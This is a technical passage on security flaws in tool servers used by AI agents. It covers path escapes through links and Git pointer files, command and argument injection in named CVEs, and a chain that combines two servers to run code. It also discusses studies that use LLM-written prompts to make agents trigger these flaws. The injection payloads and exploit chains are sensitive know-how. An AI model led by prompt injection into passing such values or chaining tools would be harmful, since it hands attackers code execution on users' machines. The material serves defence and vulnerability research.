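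The archive library node-tar used locks to avoid processing the same path twice at the same time. According to a GCVE entry, the library normalised names to NFD, which keeps "ß" and "ss" distinct, so two archive entries for the same file on disk could get separate locks. An attacker could then exploit a race to overwrite other files through a link.

### Hard links and mount points

A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file. Unlike a symbolic link, it doesn't store a path, and neither entry is the original. Suppose `/srv/work/june.txt` and `/srv/private/notes/june.txt` are hard links to one file. `realpath` returns `/srv/work/june.txt` for the first name, which is correct because the path contains no symbolic links. A file tool restricted to `/srv/work` therefore accepts the path and reads the private notes.

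A hard link is harder for an attacker to plant than a symbolic link, because its target must be on the same filesystem and normally can't be a directory. Most Linux distributions also stop users from making hard links to files they don't own unless they can already read and write those files. Git doesn't store hard links, so a cloned repository can't contain one, but a tar archive can.

To guard against hard links, a handler can open the file and refuse it if `fstat` returns a link count greater than one. This also blocks some harmless files, such as those that the JavaScript package manager pnpm shares between projects through hard links. A server that only needs to protect writes can replace the file instead of editing it, which leaves the other hard link unchanged.

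A mount point is a directory where the operating system attaches another filesystem. Linux can also make an existing directory appear at a second location, which is called a bind mount. `realpath` doesn't reveal either. If an operator mounts a credentials directory at `/srv/work/config`, its files appear inside the allowed directory. Creating a mount normally requires administrator privileges, so this is more often an operator's mistake than an attack.

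### Git's pointer files

A program may follow its own kinds of links, which the kernel doesn't recognise. In most Git repositories, `.git` is a directory that holds the history and settings, but it can also be a text file with a line such as `gitdir: /srv/other/.git`. Git then uses the directory named in that line. Submodules (repositories inside other repositories) and worktrees (extra working copies of a repository) use this feature. `realpath` doesn't follow the pointer because the kernel treats it as an ordinary file.

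The reference Git server's `--repository` setting is supposed to confine it to one repository. rulestack describes an advisory from 28 October 2026 which reported that a nested directory with a `.git` pointer let tool calls read and change a repository outside that boundary. Version 2026.10.28 fixes the flaw.

The server already had a path check, added to fix an earlier path traversal flaw, CVE-2025-68145. GitLab lists that flaw in all versions before 2025.12.18 and rates it 8.1 out of 10. The check resolved symlinks in both the configured repository path and the requested path, then confirmed that the second was inside the first. If the configured repository is `/srv/work`, a check like this would accept `/srv/work/vendor` because that directory is inside it. But if `/srv/work/vendor/.git` points to `/srv/other/.git`, Git will operate on the other repository.

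Git normally refuses to check out a file named `.git`, so an attacker can't deliver the pointer by committing it to a repository that Ana clones. The pointer has to arrive another way, such as in an archive or through a tool that writes files.

Help Net Security's *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (2026) describes a flaw in which Git checked an extremely long path under one name and then wrote it under a shorter one. An attacker could use this to replace a submodule's `.git` file with a symbolic link to a directory of malicious settings, and run code when someone cloned the repository along with its submodules. Git 2.56.1 fixes the flaw by rejecting such long paths before it can shorten them.

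In another of the six flaws, a malicious server could send a branch reference containing path traversal components, and a later update could make Git write outside its reference directory. The attack needed no symbolic link because Git turned the reference into a file path.

A Git tool can run `git rev-parse --absolute-git-dir` to find which directory Git will use, then compare its canonical path with the allowed directory. This check rejects a worktree whose main repository is outside that directory, unless the operator explicitly allows it. Another process could still change the pointer to the Git directory between the check and the next Git command.

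Restarting the reference Git server may also not update it. rulestack notes that the project's README runs the server through `uvx`, a Python tool launcher, without specifying a version. `uvx` normally downloads the latest version on first use and then reuses its cached copy, so an older version may keep running until the user requests a newer one.

### Opening a file without a second lookup

Developers can prevent a race by making the boundary check part of the operation that opens the file. The reference Git server's developers used a similar approach to fix a different flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) reports that the server's `git_add` tool used a library function that accepted paths containing `../`, so it could add files from outside the repository. The developers fixed this by having Git itself add the files, because Git checks the boundary as it adds them.

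To open an ordinary file, a program can start from a directory file descriptor, a number the kernel returns when the program opens a directory. The descriptor refers to the directory itself, not its path, so if someone renames `drafts` and puts a link in its place, a descriptor for `drafts` still refers to the original directory. The Unix call `openat` opens a path relative to such a descriptor, so the kernel doesn't have to look up the earlier part of the path again.

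`openat` still follows links and `..` in the path it receives. With the `O_NOFOLLOW` flag, it fails if the last component is a symbolic link, but it follows links in earlier components. If `/srv/work/notes` is a link to `/srv/private/notes`, opening `/srv/work/notes/june.txt` with `O_NOFOLLOW` succeeds, because `june.txt` is an ordinary file.

A program can get around this limit by opening one component at a time, so that each is the last component of its own call. In Python on Linux or macOS, this looks as follows:

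```python
import os

def open_inside(root_fd, relative):
    parts = relative.split("/")
    if any(p in ("", ".", "..") for p in parts):
        raise PermissionError("unsupported path")
    fd = os.dup(root_fd)
    try:
        for name in parts[:-1]:
            flags = os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY | os.O_NOFOLLOW
            next_fd = os.open(name, flags, dir_fd=fd)
            os.close(fd)
            fd = next_fd
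        flags = os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW | os.O_NONBLOCK
        return os.open(parts[-1], flags, dir_fd=fd)
    finally:
        os.close(fd)
```

The server opens the allowed directory once at startup and passes its descriptor as `root_fd`. The function refuses absolute paths, `..` and every symbolic link, so another process can't redirect it by adding a link partway through. `O_NONBLOCK` keeps it from waiting forever on a named pipe, a special file through which programs exchange data. The caller should still use `fstat` to confirm it has an ordinary file. The function also refuses harmless links within the allowed directory, and it doesn't detect hard links or mounts.

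### Letting the kernel enforce the boundary

Linux 5.6, released in 2020, added `openat2`, which can enforce a boundary while the kernel resolves the path. With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel refuses any path that leaves the starting directory, including through an absolute symlink. With `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, it treats the starting directory as the filesystem root for that call, so absolute symlinks start from that directory and `..` can't go above it. The table shows both flags with `/srv/work` as the starting directory.

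| Requested path | What the link stores | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes/june.txt` | `/srv/private/notes` | Refuses | Looks for `/srv/work/srv/private/notes/june.txt` |
| `notes/june.txt` | `../private/notes` | Refuses | Looks for `/srv/work/private/notes/june.txt` |
| `latest/plan.txt` | `v2` | Opens `/srv/work/v2/plan.txt` | Opens `/srv/work/v2/plan.txt` |
| `latest/plan.txt` | `/srv/work/v2` | Refuses | Looks for `/srv/work/srv/work/v2/plan.txt` |

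`RESOLVE_BENEATH` suits most file tools, because a path that leads outside the directory produces a clear error. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` is more useful for a directory that contains a complete filesystem, such as an unpacked container image, whose absolute links should refer to files inside the image. Neither flag handles an absolute link within an ordinary project as its creator intended, as the last row shows.

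If another process renames a directory or changes a mount while the kernel is resolving a `..`, the kernel may return a temporary error, and the program can try again. If `openat2` isn't available, for example because the kernel is too old, the server should refuse the request or open the path one component at a time. Falling back to an ordinary `open` would bring the race back.

`openat2` also has a `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` flag, which blocks path resolution from crossing mount points, including bind mounts. None of its flags detects hard links, and none stops Git from following a `.git` pointer file, because Git reads the file and then opens the directory it names in a separate call.

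Go 1.24, released in 2025, introduced similar protection through `os.Root`. A program opens the allowed directory as a root and uses the root's methods to open, create or delete files below it. These methods follow relative symlinks that stay inside the root, but refuse absolute symlinks and anything that leads outside. A file server written in Go can use them instead of resolving, checking and opening a path in separate steps.

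According to Go's documentation, `os.Root` doesn't block mount points or device files, and some methods that change permissions or ownership can still be vulnerable to race conditions on Unix systems. In programs compiled to run in a JavaScript environment, `os.Root` can't guarantee that file operations stay inside the root directory.

### Creating and replacing files

A tool that creates files can use exclusive creation (the flags `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL` together), in which the kernel creates a file only if nothing already has that name. The call fails if the last component of the path is a symbolic link, even a broken one, so it prevents the broken-link problem described in the previous section. It still follows links in earlier components, and it can't replace an existing file.

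To replace a file, the tool can write the new contents to a temporary file in the same directory, using exclusive creation and an unpredictable name. It then renames that file to the final name. The kernel does this atomically, so other programs see either the old file or the complete new one. If the final name is a symbolic link, the rename replaces the link and leaves the link's target unchanged.

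In 2025, Anthropic's reference filesystem server used both techniques to write files. Neither technique protects against someone replacing a parent directory with a link, because the kernel resolves the parent directories again for each call. The tool needs directory descriptors to prevent that. Atomic replacement can also change a file's owner and permissions, and it turns a link the user wanted to keep into an ordinary file.

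### What Python and Node.js offer

Python provides most of these operations on Linux and macOS. Functions such as `os.open`, `os.mkdir` and `os.unlink` accept a directory descriptor through `dir_fd`, and `os.replace` accepts one for each of its two paths. The `"x"` mode of `open` creates a file only if it doesn't already exist. Python 3.14 has no standard function for `openat2`, but developers can call it through a library such as libpathrs. The `pathlib` methods used in `resolve_inside` take paths rather than directory descriptors, so preventing the race requires the lower-level functions.

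On macOS, Python also offers `os.O_NOFOLLOW_ANY`, which makes an open fail if any part of the path is a symlink. A handler can resolve the path, check the canonical result and open that result with this flag. The canonical path contained no links when it was resolved, so the open fails if a link has been added since.

Node.js offers less. Its standard `fs` functions support `O_NOFOLLOW` on Unix systems, exclusive creation through the `"wx"` flag, and renaming, but they have no equivalent of `dir_fd`. A Node.js server on Linux can instead open a file first and then check where it came from:

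```js
import { open, readlink } from "node:fs/promises";
import { constants } from "node:fs";

async function openInside(root, path) {
  const flags = constants.O_RDONLY | constants.O_NONBLOCK;
  const file = await open(path, flags);
  try {
    const actual = await readlink(`/proc/self/fd/${file.fd}`);
    if (!isInside(root, actual)) throw new Error("outside directory");
    return file;
  } catch (error) {
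    await file.close();
    throw error;
  }
}
```

`/proc/self/fd` is a Linux directory that lists the files a process has open. `root` is the canonical path of the allowed directory, and `isInside` compares the two paths component by component. The function checks the location of the file it has already opened, and the tool reads from that same open file, so replacing a directory later has no effect. The catch block closes the file and rethrows the error, so it can't accept a file that the check refused.

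A tool that writes could do harm if it creates or empties a file before checking the location. To change an existing file, the tool should open it without emptying it, check its location and only then write. To create a new file, it can open the parent directory, check that directory's location and create the file through the directory's entry in `/proc/self/fd`, using exclusive creation.

These methods don't work on Windows, where Python doesn't support `dir_fd` for opening files and neither language offers `O_NOFOLLOW`. A server there can still create files exclusively, but preventing a change to a parent directory requires native Windows code or a library that provides it.

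## How does a tool argument become a command?

Many tool servers start another program to do part of their work, such as `grep` to search files or Git to show recent changes. They can pass the model's arguments to that program in two ways. Command injection depends on the first, in which the server writes the whole command line as one string and hands it to a shell. In the second, the server gives the operating system the program's name and a list of separate arguments.

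### How a shell reads a string

On Unix systems, the kernel doesn't work with command lines. To start a program, a process makes a system call with the program's path and an array of strings, one for each argument, and the new program receives those strings unchanged. When someone types `grep -rn plan` in a terminal, the shell builds the array from the text, roughly as follows:

1. It splits the text into words and operators. Spaces separate words, while `;`, `&`, `|` and line breaks end one command and begin the next.
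2. It expands some of the words. `$HOME` becomes the value of a variable, and `*.txt` becomes a list of matching filenames. To expand `$(date)`, the shell runs the `date` command and inserts its output.
3. It connects the command to any files whose names follow `<` or `>`.
4. It starts each command with its own array of arguments.

Quotation marks turn off some of these steps. The shell treats everything inside single quotes as literal text, but it still expands `$HOME` and `$(date)` inside double quotes.

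In Node.js, `exec` passes its command string to a shell. According to Node.js' *Child process*, the default shell is `/bin/sh` on Unix and the program named in the `ComSpec` variable, normally `cmd.exe`, on Windows. `execFile` and `spawn` start a program directly unless the developer turns on their `shell` option. Python's `subprocess.run` uses a shell only with `shell=True`. The application is then responsible for quoting spaces and special characters, according to the Python documentation quoted by aldwinaldwin (2019) in Python's bug tracker.

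### One search, with and without a shell

Suppose a search tool runs `grep` in `/srv/work` to find a pattern that the model supplies. The option `-r` searches subdirectories and `-n` prints line numbers. A Node.js developer could write the call in either of these ways:

```js
// Through a shell
exec(`grep -rn ${pattern}`, { cwd: "/srv/work" }, callback);

// Without a shell
execFile("grep", ["-rn", pattern], { cwd: "/srv/work" }, callback);
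```

Both calls do the same thing if the pattern is `plan`. The table shows what happens if it is `x; date`.

| Call | What the shell receives | What `grep` receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node.js `exec("grep -rn " + pattern)` | `grep -rn x; date` | `-rn` and `x` | `grep` searches for `x`, then the shell runs `date` |
| Python `run("grep -rn " + pattern, shell=True)` | `grep -rn x; date` | `-rn` and `x` | Same |
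| Node.js `spawn("grep", ["-rn", pattern], {shell: true})` | `grep -rn x; date` | `-rn` and `x` | Same |
| Node.js `execFile("grep", ["-rn", pattern])` | No shell | `-rn` and `x; date` | `grep` searches for the text `x; date` |
| Node.js `spawn("grep", ["-rn", pattern])` | No shell | `-rn` and `x; date` | Same |
| Python `run(["grep", "-rn", pattern])` | No shell | `-rn` and `x; date` | Same |

Here the extra command only prints the time, but it could be any command that the server's account can run.

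When a developer passes separate arguments to `spawn` with `shell: true`, Node.js joins them with spaces, without escaping anything, and gives the result to the shell. A reviewer could easily miss the problem because the code does supply the arguments separately. Node.js has deprecated passing separate arguments with `shell: true`.

Another mistake is to build one command string and then split it into a list, for example with Python's `shlex.split`. No shell runs, so the value `x; date` doesn't run `date`. But `grep` receives `x;` and `date` as separate arguments and searches for `x;` in a file named `date`, so the model's value has added an argument the developer didn't plan for.

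The shell version also fails in ordinary use. Given the pattern `release notes`, it searches for `release` in a file named `notes`. A developer who notices this may put double quotes around the pattern, so that the shell treats spaces and semicolons as text. The shell will still run `$(date)` inside those quotes, and a double quote in the pattern will end them early.

### A port number in a shell command

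The package create-mcp-server-stdio is a template for new tool servers. It includes a tool, `which-app-on-port`, that looks up which application is using a network port. CVE-2025-54994 concerns this tool. The code in OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025) runs `lsof` to find the ID of the process and then `ps` to find its name. Shortened, it does this:

```js
exec(`lsof -t -i tcp:${port}`, (error, output) => {
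  const pid = output.trim();
  exec(`ps -p ${pid} -o comm=`, callback);
});
```

OSV rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and describes an attack in which prompt injection leads a model to put shell characters in `port`. But the tool declares `port` as `z.number()`, using Zod, a JavaScript library that checks values against a schema. If the server enforced that declaration, it would reject a string containing a semicolon before the string reached `exec`.

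The server probably did enforce the number check. In the finder's own write-up, Node.js Security's *Command Injection Vulnerability in Create MCP Server STDIO Tool*, the attack depends on getting around that check. The write-up suggests type coercion (automatic conversion between types) as one way, but doesn't demonstrate a bypass. domdomegg's *Consider type coercion for tool arguments* reports the opposite problem with MCP's official TypeScript development kit: Zod rejects otherwise valid calls when a model writes `"1"` instead of `1`. Model Context Protocol's documentation for version 2 of the kit also says that it validates arguments before the handler runs. In its example, a call with the value 99 for an argument limited to 5 returns an error, and the handler never starts. This evidence concerns the kit in general and a later version of it, so it doesn't prove how the vulnerable release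 behaved.

If the check did run, the attack through `port` doesn't work. When JavaScript converts a number to text, the result contains only digits, a sign, a decimal point and the letter `e`, or a word such as `Infinity`. None of these has a special meaning to a shell here. The worst an attacker could do is send an impossible port number, which `lsof` would reject. OSV's score of 9.3 therefore seems to depend on a bypass that nobody has shown.

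The code still needed fixing, especially because other developers copy templates. A developer might change `port` to a string so that the tool accepts service names such as `http`, and that change would make the server exploitable.

The `pid` variable has no schema because it comes from the output of `lsof`, which prints one process ID per line. If two processes use the port, `pid` contains a line break, and the shell tries to run the second ID as a command. The command fails harmlessly, but this happens without any attacker.

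Version 0.0.13 fixes the flaw. Node.js Security's suggested repair replaces both `exec` calls with `execFile` and requires the port to be a whole number from 1 to 65535 and the process ID to contain only digits. Node.js Security's *Enhancing MCP Server Security* also switches to `execFile`, and suggests testing the change with a `curl` command whose URL contains a semicolon followed by a command that creates a file. Because the URL is unquoted, Bash would split the line at the semicolon and create the file on the tester's machine whatever the server did, so even a repaired server would look vulnerable.

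### What a schema can prevent

A schema is a good defence when the type it requires can't contain shell syntax. Numbers, booleans and choices from a short list of fixed words can't. Declaring the search tool's pattern as a string would still let `x; date` through.

The check also has to run. TypeScript removes type declarations when it compiles a program, so writing `port: number` in a function's definition doesn't check what the model sends. The development kit's lower-level interface leaves validation to the developer. In *How to Validate MCP Tool Inputs*, a guide from the vendor Fast.io, the handler for such a server calls Zod itself. If the developer forgot that call, the schema would only describe the arguments to the model.

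domdomegg proposes having the kit convert values such as `"1"` to numbers, because models sometimes write the wrong type. This is safe as long as the conversion rejects strings like `"one"`, as Zod's does, and the handler uses the converted number instead of the original string.

### A project path in a shell command

The server godot-mcp lets an AI model work with the Godot game engine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25546* (2026) describes how its `executeOperation` function passed `projectPath`, an argument from the model, to `exec`. The flaw affected every tool that took a project path, including those for creating a scene and loading an image. With the other arguments left out, the faulty call and its replacement looked roughly like this:

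```js
// Before version 0.1.1
exec(`godot --path ${projectPath}`, callback);

// From version 0.1.1
execFile("godot", ["--path", projectPath], callback);
```

GCVE's *GHSA-8jx2-rhfh-q928* (2026) confirms that the developers fixed the flaw by switching to `execFile`, and lists no workaround for older versions.

A type check would not have helped, because a path, unlike the port number, has to be a string, and neither would checking that the path exists. Unix allows any character in a filename except a slash and a null byte, so a directory can be called `game; date`. Git can store such a name, so it can arrive in a cloned repository. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25546*, an AI-generated entry, reports that the server looked for a Godot project file in the directory before running the command, but an attacker can pass that check by putting one there. Even a correct check that the canonical path is inside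 `/srv/work` would accept `/srv/work/game; date`.

Wiz also reports that the fix's author found AI agents quite good at recognising the injection but warned against relying on this as a security control. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54073* (2025) reports the same mistake in all versions before 0.1.28 of mcp-package-docs, a server for looking up software documentation.

### Which remedies work best

The remedies below run from the strongest to the weakest.

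1. Don't start another program. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, gives an unsafe Python example that lists a directory by adding its name to a shell command. Python's `os.scandir` lists a directory without starting any program. Developers should check that a library doesn't start one internally, since several Git libraries run the ordinary Git program.
2. Pass separate arguments with `execFile`, `spawn` without a shell, or Python's list form. On Unix, this prevents command injection completely unless the program being started is itself a shell or passes its arguments to one. For example, `ssh` sends its command to a shell on the remote machine.
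3. Accept only values on an allowlist, such as a fixed set of commands or names made up of letters and digits. This suits branch names but not search patterns, which can legitimately contain almost anything. The test has to cover the whole value. In Python, a regular expression ending in `$` also accepts a line break at the end, so `re.fullmatch` is safer.
4. Escape the value so that the shell treats it as one word. Python's `shlex.quote` turns `x; date` into `'x; date'` and handles quotes inside the value. It only works for Unix shells. Python's *subprocess docs don't qualify the instruction to use shlex.quote by OS*, a bug report, includes an example in which Windows starts the calculator even though the developer used the function correctly. A developer who forgets to escape a single value brings the flaw back.
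5. Reject values that contain characters on a blocklist. This is the weakest remedy and shouldn't be the only one.

Blocklists fail because shells have many ways to start a command. A blocklist of `;`, `&` and `|` still allows `$(date)`, its older form with backticks, and a line break followed by `date`. Shells also differ in which characters they treat as special. In `cmd.exe`, `%` marks a variable and `^` is the escape character, so a list written for Linux is incomplete on Windows.

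A blocklist also rejects legitimate values, such as a search for `R&D` or the pattern `draft|final`, which matches either word. When users complain, the developer may unblock the character and reopen the flaw. An omission from a blocklist can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it, whereas someone will probably report an allowlist that rejects valid requests.

### Batch files on Windows

Passing arguments separately is less reliable on Windows, where a new program receives a single command-line string and has to split it into arguments itself. Python and Node.js quote the arguments according to the rules that most Windows programs follow. But Windows runs batch files (`.bat` or `.cmd`) through `cmd.exe`, which follows different rules, so part of an argument can become a command even if the developer used Python's list form. Python's *subprocess.Popen on a Windows batch file always acts as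 if shell=True*, another bug report, concludes that running a batch file directly carries the same risks as `shell=True`.

Node.js doesn't allow `execFile` to start batch files. Its documentation lists three alternatives, all of which involve a shell. Tool developers run into this often because `npm` and `npx`, the usual commands for installing and running JavaScript packages, are batch files on Windows. Code that works on Linux fails there. Adding `shell: true` fixes this but allows command injection. It's safer to start `node` directly and give it the path of the JavaScript file that the batch file would run. If the server has to use a batch file, it should accept only allowlisted values.

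### When a program reads a value as an option

Passing arguments separately doesn't prevent argument injection, because many programs treat any value that begins with a dash as an option. If a search tool calls `execFile("grep", ["-rn", pattern])` with the pattern `--version`, `grep` prints its version number and searches nothing.

Argument injection can be as serious as command injection because some programs have options that write to a chosen file, load different settings or start another program.

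Many programs accept `--` as a marker that ends the options. In the call below, `grep` searches for the text `--version`:

```python
subprocess.run(
    ["grep", "-rn", "--", pattern],
    cwd="/srv/work", capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=10,
)
```

A fixed prefix also prevents a value from being read as an option. The repaired port tool passes a single argument such as `tcp:8080`, which always begins with `tcp:` and so can't begin with a dash. An absolute path always begins with a slash on Unix, and a developer can put `./` in front of a relative one.

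The server can also refuse any value that begins with a dash. This rejects no valid Git branch names, because Git doesn't allow them to begin with a dash, but it would reject a programmer's legitimate search for `->`.

### Three flaws in the reference Git server

The security company Cyata found argument injection and two related flaws in the reference Git server, which Anthropic maintained. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes all three.

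| Identifier | What the server did | What an attacker could do | How the developers fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Let `git_init` create a repository in any directory | Turn a private directory into a repository and read its files through Git | Removed the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Passed values to Git that Git could read as options | Overwrite files | Refused leading dashes and checked that the value named a real revision |
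| CVE-2025-68145 | Never compared the requested repository with the one set by `--repository` | Use any repository that the server's account could open | Added a path check |

The path check added for CVE-2025-68145 is the one that a `.git` pointer file later got around.

The argument injection flaw affected the tools `git_diff` and `git_checkout`. The first of these compares the current files with a branch or an earlier version, which the model names in `target`. The faulty line was:

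```python
return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

`repo.git.diff` belongs to a Python library that starts Git with separate arguments, so a `target` of `x; date` would only produce an error about an unknown revision. But with a `target` of `--stat`, Git prints a summary of changes instead of the changes themselves. Git's `--output` option writes the result to a file, and Cyata found that an attacker could use it to overwrite any file the server's account could write to. The comparison is usually empty, so the attack normally erases the file's contents.

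The usual `--` marker doesn't solve this problem, because `git diff` uses it to separate revisions from filenames. If the server put `--` before `target`, Git would look for a file with that name instead of a branch. Git has a separate marker for this, `--end-of-options`, but some Git commands have at times mishandled it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the developers instead rejected any value that begins with a dash and used Git's `rev-parse` command to confirm that any other value names a real revision. The repository's existing revisions are, in effect, an allowlist.

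Cyata first reported the problems with repository paths on 24 June 2025, and the report was closed as informative a day later. The researchers found the argument injection flaw and a way to run code, and reported both on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it in September. On 17 December, 176 days after the first report, Cyata's three findings received CVE numbers and the developers committed a fix.

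The developers may have removed `git_init` in September, before making the other two fixes. Particle.news' *Anthropic Patches Git MCP Server Flaws Enabling Prompt-Injection RCE* lists fixes in versions 2025.9.25 and 2025.12.18, and INCIBE and OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) date the other two to December. Their entries name version 2025.12.17, while Cyata recommends 2025.12.18 or later.

### How two servers together could run code

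Cyata's researchers ran code by combining the Git server with Anthropic's filesystem server, although neither has a tool for running commands. They used a normal Git feature that runs a command specified in Git's settings on certain files when someone stages them (marks them for the next commit). Developers use this feature to reformat files automatically, for example.

The Git server could create a repository in any directory. The repository's settings are an ordinary text file, so the filesystem server could add a command to them if the directory was one it was allowed to access. When the Git server later staged a file, Git ran that command with the Git server's permissions. An AI code editor's built-in file-writing tool could add the command instead of the filesystem server.

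Separate arguments would not have prevented this, because the command came from a file, not a tool argument. The filesystem server's path check correctly accepted the settings file, which was inside the allowed directory. The server couldn't mark files as executable, which ruled out Git's hooks, the scripts that Git runs at certain moments. But the commands in Git's settings don't need that permission, because Git runs them through a shell.

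Severity scores don't reflect this kind of risk because each one covers a single flaw. INCIBE gives the argument injection flaw a CVSS v4 score of 6.3, and OSV gives the missing repository check 6.4, both medium. The Hacker News (2026) reports 6.4 for the first flaw and 6.3 for the second. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* quotes Cyata calling the two servers a "toxic combination" and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

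Without `git_init`, an attacker can no longer use the Git server to create the repository. But a file tool that can write to an existing repository's `.git` directory can still change that repository's settings. A file server can block these writes if it also blocks names such as `.GIT` on filesystems that ignore letter case. Cyata advises users to review which servers they run together and to watch for `.git` directories in unexpected places.

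### When a server's reply reaches the client's shell

A malicious server can also inject commands into the client that connects to it. In July 2025, JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) described such a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to remote servers. When a server requires the user to sign in, it supplies the address of a sign-in page. On Windows, mcp-remote opened this address with a JavaScript package called `open`, which placed it inside a PowerShell command, and PowerShell ran any command hidden in the address. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. At first JFrog couldn't add arguments to the hidden command, because the code that parsed the address encoded every space. JFrog then bypassed this accidental filter, much as attackers bypass a blocklist, by finding a form of address that the parser left unchanged.

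The AI coding agent OpenCode had almost the same flaw on Windows and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, as The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports. OpenCode used an old version of `open`, and the attack worked only if a user started the sign-in. Requiring an HTTPS address would not have stopped the attack, because an ordinary HTTPS address could contain the command. OpenCode's developer, Anomaly, fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 by updating the package. Anomaly considers the servers that users configure to be outside its trust boundary and didn't request a CVE number, so vulnerability scanners won't flag the affected versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32.

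## How common are these flaws in published tool servers?

Researchers found most of the flaws described so far by examining one server at a time. Others have examined hundreds or thousands of servers and report flaws in anywhere from about 0.2% to more than 7% of them. These studies covered different collections of servers and counted different things as flaws. None measured how many of the servers people actually run are vulnerable.

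### Flaws confirmed by running the server

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, searched GitHub for MCP-related keywords and found 47,647 public repositories. They removed clients, development kits, documentation and copies of other projects, and kept only servers in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, which left 39,884. Their tool, also called VIPER-MCP, looks for command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address of the attacker's choice, such as one on a private network. It works as follows:

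1. CodeQL, a program for searching source code, traces data from tool arguments to calls that run commands, open files or fetch web addresses. It raises an alert if the data can reach such a call without passing through a defence it recognises.
2. A second set of searches works out which tool contains the suspicious code.
3. A language model writes four prompts, each worded differently, to make an agent call that tool with a harmful value.
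4. An agent receives each prompt while connected to a running copy of the server. Extra code in the server records what reaches the dangerous calls.
5. If the agent picked the wrong tool, the model rewords the prompt. If the agent picked the right tool but the value didn't get through, the model changes the value. VIPER-MCP then tries again.

The researchers counted a flaw only if the agent called the intended tool, the attacker's value reached the dangerous call, and the call had a visible effect. They found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the paper was written. Even if every flaw were in a different repository, only 0.27% of the collection would be affected. These figures leave out flaws that were already public.

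The tests also showed that models often change an attacker's value before passing it to a tool. With the context-sync server, the model kept escaping special characters or replacing the value with an ordinary filename, and VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to get a command through. An attacker who hides text in a web page may not get eight attempts with detailed feedback after each one. VIPER-MCP also gave its prompts directly to the agent, whereas an attacker's text would often arrive while the agent was working on a user's request. The study therefore shows that an agent can trigger these flaws, but not how often a real prompt injection would succeed.

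The paper's appendix lists the type of each flaw that received a CVE number. It has 66 entries, but the text gives the total as 67.

| Type of flaw | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 34 | 52% |
| Path traversal | 23 | 35% |
| SSRF | 8 | 12% |
| Both SSRF and path traversal | 1 | 2% |

One of the command injection flaws is in bytebot, a computer-use agent with about 11,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub. Command injection is the most common flaw in the table, even though VIPER-MCP lists 202 dangerous calls for files and only 71 for running commands.

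### How reliable are VIPER-MCP's error rates?

The researchers compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 benign ones. MCPSafetyScanner uses AI agents to probe a running server without tracing its code. Cisco's MCP Scanner relies mainly on tool descriptions and other information about the server. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms and missed 7.7% of the vulnerable servers, while the other two scanners missed far more.

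The vulnerable set favours VIPER-MCP, which had already found a flaw in 67 of the 130 servers. The other 63 came from public CVE records. Sun and colleagues attribute all ten of VIPER-MCP's misses to kinds of flaws it doesn't check for, such as SQL injection (input that changes a database query). Its own discoveries are all of the three kinds it does check for, so the ten misses must be among the 63 public cases. Its miss rate on independently discovered flaws is therefore 15.9%, about twice the published figure.

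The paper doesn't split the other scanners' misses in the same way. MCPSafetyScanner missed 83 cases in total, so even if it missed all 67 of VIPER-MCP's discoveries, it also missed at least 16 of the public cases.

| Scanner | False alarms (130 benign servers) | Missed (130 vulnerable servers) | Missed (63 public cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) | 10 (15.9%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) | At least 16 (25.4%) |
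| Cisco MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) | At least 28 (44.4%) |

VIPER-MCP therefore still does best on the public cases, though its lead over MCPSafetyScanner may be much smaller than the published rates suggest.

The researchers chose benign servers with a similar mix of languages and numbers of tools, and two security experts checked that they had no exploitable flaws of the relevant kinds. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on the 130 servers, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. This uncertainty matters little for the 106 flaws, because each had a visible effect when VIPER-MCP tested it.

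The 106 flaws are best read as a minimum, because the miss rate was probably higher in the full search than in this comparison. The comparison included only public cases that the researchers could rebuild and run, but some servers on GitHub depend on outside services that weren't available during automatic testing. The result also depends on the language model. VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers with GPT-5.4 in every role, but in only 84 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

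### Pattern matches in the official registry

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined MCP's official public registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. He obtained code for 14,353 of them and searched it with regular expressions for signs of eight types of security problem. The scanner didn't run the servers or trace whether an argument could reach a dangerous call.

The scanner flagged 152 servers for command or code injection, or 1.06% (95% confidence interval 0.90% to 1.24%). Kraishan then checked 42 of these findings by hand, each from a different server, and judged only seven to be real. He used this result to correct the rate:

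152 / 14,353 × 7 / 42 ≈ 0.18%

The scanner found real injection flaws in an estimated 0.18% of servers (interval 0.09% to 0.32%), or about 25 servers. One person made all the judgements and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, which keeps the estimate low.

Kraishan treats the corrected rate as a lower bound because it doesn't include flaws that the scanner missed. He also checked 120 files that the scanner hadn't flagged and found no injection flaws. But this sample is too small to show that such flaws are rare, since it might include none even if as many as about 2.5% of unflagged files had one. The scan covered an average of 19 files per repository, so the missed flaws could outnumber the ones it found.

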